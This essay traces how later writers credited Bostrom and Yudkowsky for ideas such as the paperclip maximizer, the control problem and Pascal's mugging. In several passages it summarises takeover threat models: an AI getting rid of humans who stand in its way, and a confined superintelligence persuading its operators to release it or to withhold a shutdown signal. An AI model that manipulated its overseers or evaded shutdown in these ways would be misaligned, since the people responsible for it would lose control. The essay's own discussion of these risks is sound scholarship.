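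Another note shows why a limited goal might not make an AI safe. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, but it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it has a reason to keep checking. Bostrom says it could acquire resources for further tests indefinitely, provided that doing so had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

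Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1 to the agent and that it is 99% sure it has succeeded. A check that raises this to 99.9% is worth 0.009, and another that raises it to 99.99% is worth 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking keeps going. If each check used resources worth 0.001 to the agent, it would carry out the first and skip the second. The argument therefore shows that a small target isn't enough by itself to stop an AI from taking over the world, but it doesn't show that every AI with a small target would do so.

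Bostrom repeated the example on a larger scale two years later in his book. The computer scientist Ernest Davis retells it in his critical review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014). In his retelling, people instruct the AI to make paperclips, and after making a million it uses up the universe checking its count. Nobody gives that instruction in Bostrom's 2003 paper, so the later version is much closer to the popular story that Yudkowsky dislikes.

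The example supports the central argument of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). The first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it. The orthogonality thesis implies that it need not share human values, and instrumental convergence implies that it would probably seek resources and security whatever its values were. Humans could threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use, so even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have reason to get rid of them.

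### New names for old failures

Bostrom gives names to several ways a superintelligence could go wrong. In "perverse instantiation", it satisfies its makers' goal in a way they never intended. If they tell it to make people smile, it might fix everyone's face in a permanent smile. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, compares this to a genie that does what people ask rather than what they wish they had asked. He adds an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI that must keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

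The name for this danger is new, but the idea is older than Oxford's or the Institute's writing on it. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online group reading the book, calls it "a very old idea" and mentions genies, King Midas and *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story from 1947.

The smiling faces may have a closer source, though. Yudkowsky had attacked Hibbard's plan in a book that Bostrom edited, and Bostrom could easily have remembered the exchange. He could also have thought of the example himself, since smiling is the most obvious sign of happiness for a programmer to use.

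"Infrastructure profusion" means that an AI turns a large part of the universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. The book's examples include the paperclips and an AI that covers everything in computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The second example is nearly the same as the solar-system calculator that Bostrom described in 2001.

Bostrom had traced the earlier disaster to a particular error by the AI's makers, whereas the new term, "infrastructure profusion", describes only the result. This suits his later argument better, because an AI could reach the same result with a goal its makers had fully intended. The term fits the paperclip example a little awkwardly, since paperclips are the product, not the equipment. It fits the limited version better, in which most of the universe is used to check the count.

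### From friendliness to control

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build their nests. Nearly all of them fly off to look for an owl egg, while two or three stay behind to work out how to tame an owl. Those who stay have no owl to practise on, and they fear the others will return before they finish.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do the "control problem". In 2003 he had simply written that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. The book still uses Yudkowsky's word "friendly", but no longer as the name for the whole task. In the preface, Bostrom warns that an "unfriendly superintelligence" would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and a box in the section on how an AI might learn values is titled "An AI that wants to be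 friendly".

The control problem is broader than Friendly AI. Bostrom divides the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do, through methods such as confining it, giving it incentives to behave, keeping it less capable than it could be, and setting "tripwires" that shut it down at signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals. Developers could specify its values or rules directly, restrict it to modest goals, give it a procedure for finding the right values, or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.

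Friendly AI and CEV both fall under what Bostrom calls "motivation selection", with CEV as his main example of a procedure for finding values. The term is therefore a new name for the kind of work Yudkowsky had been doing since 2001, but it also covers approaches he had not taken.

Bostrom lists confinement under capability control as "boxing methods". The word was familiar from Yudkowsky's games, which he had used to argue that people should not rely on a box to contain an AI. Bostrom includes boxing among the methods to examine despite its weaknesses.

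Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates the problem on both sides. For capability control, he suggests hiding a device inside the machine that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. This might work against an AI that couldn't find the device, but not against one that persuaded its operators not to send the signal, which was the possibility that worried Yudkowsky in 2002.

On motivation, Davis argues that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality very well. If it understood human morality, he sees no great technical difficulty in getting it to follow it. He would give the AI a list of admirable dead people and forbid it to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. (He wants them dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions.)

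The orthogonality thesis is a partial answer to Davis's question of why engineers couldn't connect an understanding of morality to a wish to obey it. A con man may know exactly what his victims consider wrong and do it anyway, so the understanding does not by itself produce the wish. But the thesis doesn't establish how hard it would be to connect the two. Bostrom needs a separate argument that this is difficult, and making that connection was the problem Yudkowsky had regarded as unique to Friendly AI.

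### Thanks, notes and the village idiot

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks sixty people, including Yudkowsky, for discussions that helped to clarify his thinking. He thanks a smaller group, including Muehlhauser and Nick Hay, for especially detailed comments. Hay had discussed Pascal's mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006. Bostrom says he tried to be "somewhat diligent" with his citations, but that he had too many influences to document fully.

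Acknowledgements like these don't connect Yudkowsky with any particular idea, so they can't show whether Bostrom credits him for the paperclip example or the AI box. That depends on the endnotes to the chapters on failure and control.

In one case the credit is impossible to miss, because it is in the main text. Bostrom is discussing how quickly an AI might pass from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it. He uses a simple formula:

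rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is roughly the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the effort stays at 10 units while recalcitrance falls from 5 to 1, the rate of improvement rises from 2 to 10.

Bostrom thinks people may overestimate recalcitrance because they place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. An AI moving steadily up that scale would seem stupid for a long time, then might pass from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month.

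Bostrom credits Yudkowsky by name for this idea, the example and the wording, quotes him at length and adds a diagram of the scale. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in his 2006 draft, where the whole range from the idiot to Einstein fits into "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human.

Reviewers repeated the credit to Yudkowsky. Brundage writes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky on this point, and Davis writes that Bostrom is quoting Yudkowsky. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, remembers the example from Yudkowsky's conference talks. Brundage also explains the orthogonality thesis, but he presents it as Bostrom's and does not mention Yudkowsky there.

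Bostrom adds, in the caption to his diagram, that it will almost certainly be harder to build a machine as clever as the village idiot than to improve that machine until it surpasses every human. Davis accepts the comparison as "true and important" but rejects this conclusion. He argues that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, so improving the machine could be the slow step. He also says faster hardware would not necessarily help, because a faster machine only reaches sooner what a slower one would reach eventually.

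Bostrom also imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, but so fast that it masters the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks. It would then know far more than any human, which is a separate advantage from thinking quickly. But Davis is right that the step between two minds can be hard even when they are close together on the scale. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI would stop at the human level, but a much weaker reason to expect it to pass that level in a month.

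## Whom did later writers credit, and why?

Reviewers of *Superintelligence* followed Bostrom in crediting Yudkowsky with the village idiot example. Later writers have been less consistent in crediting the five ideas. Thirteen works show some of the ways they divided the credit, but not how common each is. Eight are academic papers that mention Pascal's mugging. Several of these continue or answer Bostrom's dialogue, so they were bound to cite him. The other five are articles and reviews for general readers that describe the paperclip maximizer.

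### Pascal's mugging in academic papers

Baumann, who replied to the dialogue in *Analysis*, cited only Bostrom. Balfour says in the first footnote of *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* that he owes his structure and "broad conceit" to Bostrom and that Yudkowsky coined the term.

Balfour's mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks him for a £2 pint of beer. The money will supposedly keep a brewery's vaccine laboratory running in time to stop a plague that would wipe out humanity. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the claim about the beer one in a million, so the chance that both are true is 1 in 10¹⁵. But about 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average.

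The mugger hands Pascal some papers, which Pascal uses to check the number of future people. They include pages by Bostrom and from *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by Toby Ord. Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had commented on Bostrom's dialogue before it was published. Balfour therefore took the form of his story and the size of its stakes largely from Oxford authors, and credits Yudkowsky only with the name.

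Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defends the kind of conclusion that the mugging is supposed to make look absurd. Under what he calls Fanaticism, no matter how small a chance is or how good the certain alternative, some prize is large enough to make the chance the better choice. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or to fund research that might allow blissful lives to continue indefinitely. If the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, it is the better choice as long as the value of lives adds up without limit and success would create more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives as valuable as the one saved.

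The Effective Altruism Forum page *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* reproduces Wilkinson's introduction. He credits Bostrom's dialogue with a "compelling reductio ad absurdum" of fanatical views about a person's own interests. That description is accurate because Bostrom's mugger makes his offer to Pascal himself. For the moral version of the objection, Wilkinson cites *Infinite Ethics* and two younger philosophers, Nick Beckstead and Amanda Askell. The introduction doesn't mention Yudkowsky's post, which would have fitted there.

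Someone replying further down the page says that people "traditionally" describe Pascal's mugging in terms of costs and payoffs to themselves. That is true of Bostrom's version but not of Yudkowsky's, so Bostrom's had become the standard one, at least for this writer.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls the mugging the "classic exposition" of fanaticism about finite values and credits it to Bostrom in a note. Kaczmarek, in an undated draft titled *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, writes that Bostrom introduced the term "into the literature". This may be correct if "the literature" means academic publications, but many readers would conclude that Bostrom invented the term, which he credits to Yudkowsky in a footnote.

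Kaczmarek's example also differs from the dialogue he credits. A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Unlike the mugger in the dialogue, he doesn't ask for a probability before he names the reward, and the reward goes to other people instead of the person who pays. The example is at least as close to Yudkowsky's 2013 retelling, in which the mugger offers to save a vast number of strangers.

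Two other papers continue Bostrom's story. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal tells his friend Arnauld what just happened to him in the alley. Hiller and Hasan (2023) list Bostrom as a keyword and discuss Yudkowsky in their notes. Their mugger says he began making such deals in public "almost 15 years ago", which fits the date of Bostrom's dialogue better than that of Yudkowsky's post.

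The most recent paper, Kent's *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), credits only Yudkowsky with coining the term, spelling his name "Elizier Yudowsky". Kent, a Cambridge physicist, gives no reference, and the misspelling suggests that he was working from memory. He credits FHI, among others, with bringing the study of existential risk into the academic mainstream, and he cites *The Precipice* for the better-known risks.

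Kent wants physicists to look for new laws beyond quantum theory, partly because these might make computers, and so AI, much more powerful. He gives one route to this a 1% chance of working in the medium term. Even if his estimates were a thousand times too high, he argues, the stakes would justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to give enormous stakes much less weight. He worries that many unlikely hypotheses could dominate rational decision-making. Kent has kept Yudkowsky's problem as well as his name, because this concern is closer to Yudkowsky's 2007 worry about AI than to the story of a man meeting a mugger in an alley.

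### The wrong website

In an otherwise careful footnote, Balfour mistakenly says that Yudkowsky coined the term "on the Less Wrong forums" in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. His bibliography gives the LessWrong address, so he probably took the date and the site from the copy that LessWrong later imported from Overcoming Bias.

Hiller and Hasan also list the post under LessWrong, with the date 19 October 2007. Their reference gives the post's current location, not the blog where it appeared on that date. They could have found the original blog in the footnote on page 445 of *Pascal's Mugging*, a page they cite more than once. The footnote gives a web address containing the year and month. An online encyclopedia also says that Yudkowsky coined the term on LessWrong, and cites Bostrom's article as one of its two sources.

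People on LessWrong associated the problem with their site within about a year of its opening. The 2010 post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calls Yudkowsky's version "the LW version".

The mistaken belief that the post first appeared on LessWrong makes the two groups look more separate than they were, as if the idea had reached Oxford from an outside community. Yudkowsky had first published it on a blog that FHI had helped to start.

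### Paperclips in the press

The Economist's *Frankenstein's paperclips* (2016) describes the paperclip maximizer as "a thought experiment proposed by Nick Bostrom" and does not mention Yudkowsky. The article follows Bostrom's 2003 paper closely and quotes his words about turning the earth and then space into paperclip factories.

The Economist also repeats Bostrom's warning that a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it. The article leaves out the experimental evidence and the note citing Yudkowsky, so a reader would think the whole argument was Bostrom's. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips* reposts the same article, so it does not count as a second source for the attribution.

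Bostrom also received the criticism of the paperclip scenario. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind told The Economist that the scenario was "unrealistic", though he thought Bostrom was right to ask what would motivate an AI.

The 2014 press article on CSER's site also credits Bostrom. So does Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be a huge danger to humanity*, about a computer game in which the player makes as many paperclips as possible. The Business Insider article correctly traces Bostrom's version to his 2003 paper.

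Two other writers credit Bostrom with the paperclip idea but associate it with the wrong work. The science writer Michael Shermer describes it as a thought experiment presented in *Superintelligence*. He knew of Yudkowsky's work, having just quoted him on how fast an AI might think, but still connected the paperclips with Bostrom. Eden, in *Book Review* (2026), says outright that Bostrom introduced the idea in *Superintelligence*, which dates it 11 years too late.

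The earlier journalists had a good excuse. In 2014 or 2016, anyone looking up the paperclip maximizer would easily have found Bostrom's paper, while Yudkowsky's post was one sentence in an old mailing-list archive. Even LessWrong's reference entry credited Bostrom until its editors changed it in about 2023. Eden wrote after that change, and even before it he could have avoided his mistake by checking the 2003 paper.

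General encyclopedias don't settle the question either. One online encyclopedia's entry on instrumental convergence mentions both Yudkowsky's post and Bostrom's paper, but its entry on the paperclip game says Bostrom described the idea first.

The table shows the credit each writer gives when introducing the idea, and for Hiller and Hasan also in their notes.

| Writer | Idea | Credit to Bostrom | Credit to Yudkowsky |
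|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann (2009) | Pascal's mugging | The dialogue | None |
| Wilkinson (2020) | Pascal's mugging | An objection to fanaticism | None |
| Balfour (2021) | Pascal's mugging | The structure and conceit | The term |
| Russell (2022) | Pascal's mugging | The story | None |
| Hiller and Hasan (2023) | Pascal's mugging | The scene | The original formulation |
| Baker (2024) | Pascal's mugging | The "classic exposition" | None |
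| Kaczmarek (undated) | Pascal's mugging | The term's introduction "into the literature" | None |
| Kent (2026) | Pascal's mugging | None | The term |
| CSER (2014) | Paperclip maximizer | Creating it | None |
| The Economist (2016) | Paperclip maximizer | Proposing it | None |
| Business Insider (undated) | Paperclip maximizer | The 2003 paper | None |
| Shermer (undated) | Paperclip maximizer | Presenting it in *Superintelligence* | None |
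| Eden (2026) | Paperclip maximizer | Introducing it in *Superintelligence* | None |

### Why Yudkowsky kept the credit for some ideas

Yudkowsky has received more credit for Friendly AI and CEV. Encyclopedia entries credit him with coining the term "Friendly AI" and proposing CEV, and Russell and Norvig discuss friendliness in their textbook by summarising his 2008 chapter. Muehlhauser and Helm also treat CEV as his, but they wrote for his institute, so their paper is little evidence of what outsiders thought.

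Academic authors usually find journals and books easier to cite than blogs, which probably explains some of the credit Bostrom gets for the mugging. Kaczmarek's phrase "into the literature" suggests this habit. But Balfour cited Yudkowsky's post in an academic journal, as did Hiller and Hasan, so others could have too. The habit also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky still gets the credit for CEV, since he had only put a document online, while Bostrom discussed the idea at length in a book from Oxford University Press.

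There is better evidence that the form of Bostrom's dialogue helped him get credit. The dialogue is short and self-contained, and Pascal never finds out what he did wrong, so other philosophers can easily write a sequel in which he tries again or one of his descendants faces the same problem.

A joke from the dialogue also appears in later arguments. Bostrom's mugger tries to tempt Pascal by mentioning the "sweet little orphans" who will benefit from the deal. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton used these orphans to argue against an upper limit on moral value, since one can always imagine more of them and each matters as much as the last. Baker quotes the passage.

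Wilkinson, Baker and Kaczmarek had another reason to think of Bostrom, because they were writing about fanaticism, a problem he had discussed under that name in *Infinite Ethics*. All three cite that paper. Yudkowsky had no comparable academic paper on the subject.

Distinctive names may have helped Yudkowsky keep the credit for Friendly AI and CEV, and Kent apparently remembered who had coined "Pascal's mugging" without looking it up. But Baker and Kaczmarek credited Bostrom for Pascal's mugging. He had used the term as the title of his article, which anyone searching a philosophy database for it would find. Bostrom never published a paper called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", so people had no rival text of his to cite for that idea.

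Where Bostrom acknowledged Yudkowsky may matter more. He named Yudkowsky in the main text for CEV and the village idiot, and later writers mostly kept those attributions. He put the credit for the AI-box experiment and the name of the mugging in notes. Balfour repeated the credit for the mugging's name, but Baker did not, and The Economist dropped the one for the AI-box experiment. Bostrom named nobody for the paperclips, and all five popular accounts credit him alone. These are too few cases to establish a rule, and journalists might have credited Bostrom with the paperclips anyway because he was the first to describe them in any detail.

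Eden makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom relies too heavily on Yudkowsky and a few others, which "crowds out some of the other important thinkers". This is only one reviewer's opinion, and he doesn't name the thinkers he means. Yudkowsky could still deserve more credit for the paperclips, since Bostrom could have relied on him too much in one chapter and left him out of another.

The chapter on choosing an AI's values gives some support to the complaint. Bostrom quotes the full definition of CEV in the main text but mentions earlier philosophers such as Railton and Rawls only in a note. Eden also finds that the book has slightly too many notes, and that nothing distinguishes the citations from the digressions. A reader who stops checking the notes for that reason will still learn about Yudkowsky but may miss the earlier philosophers.
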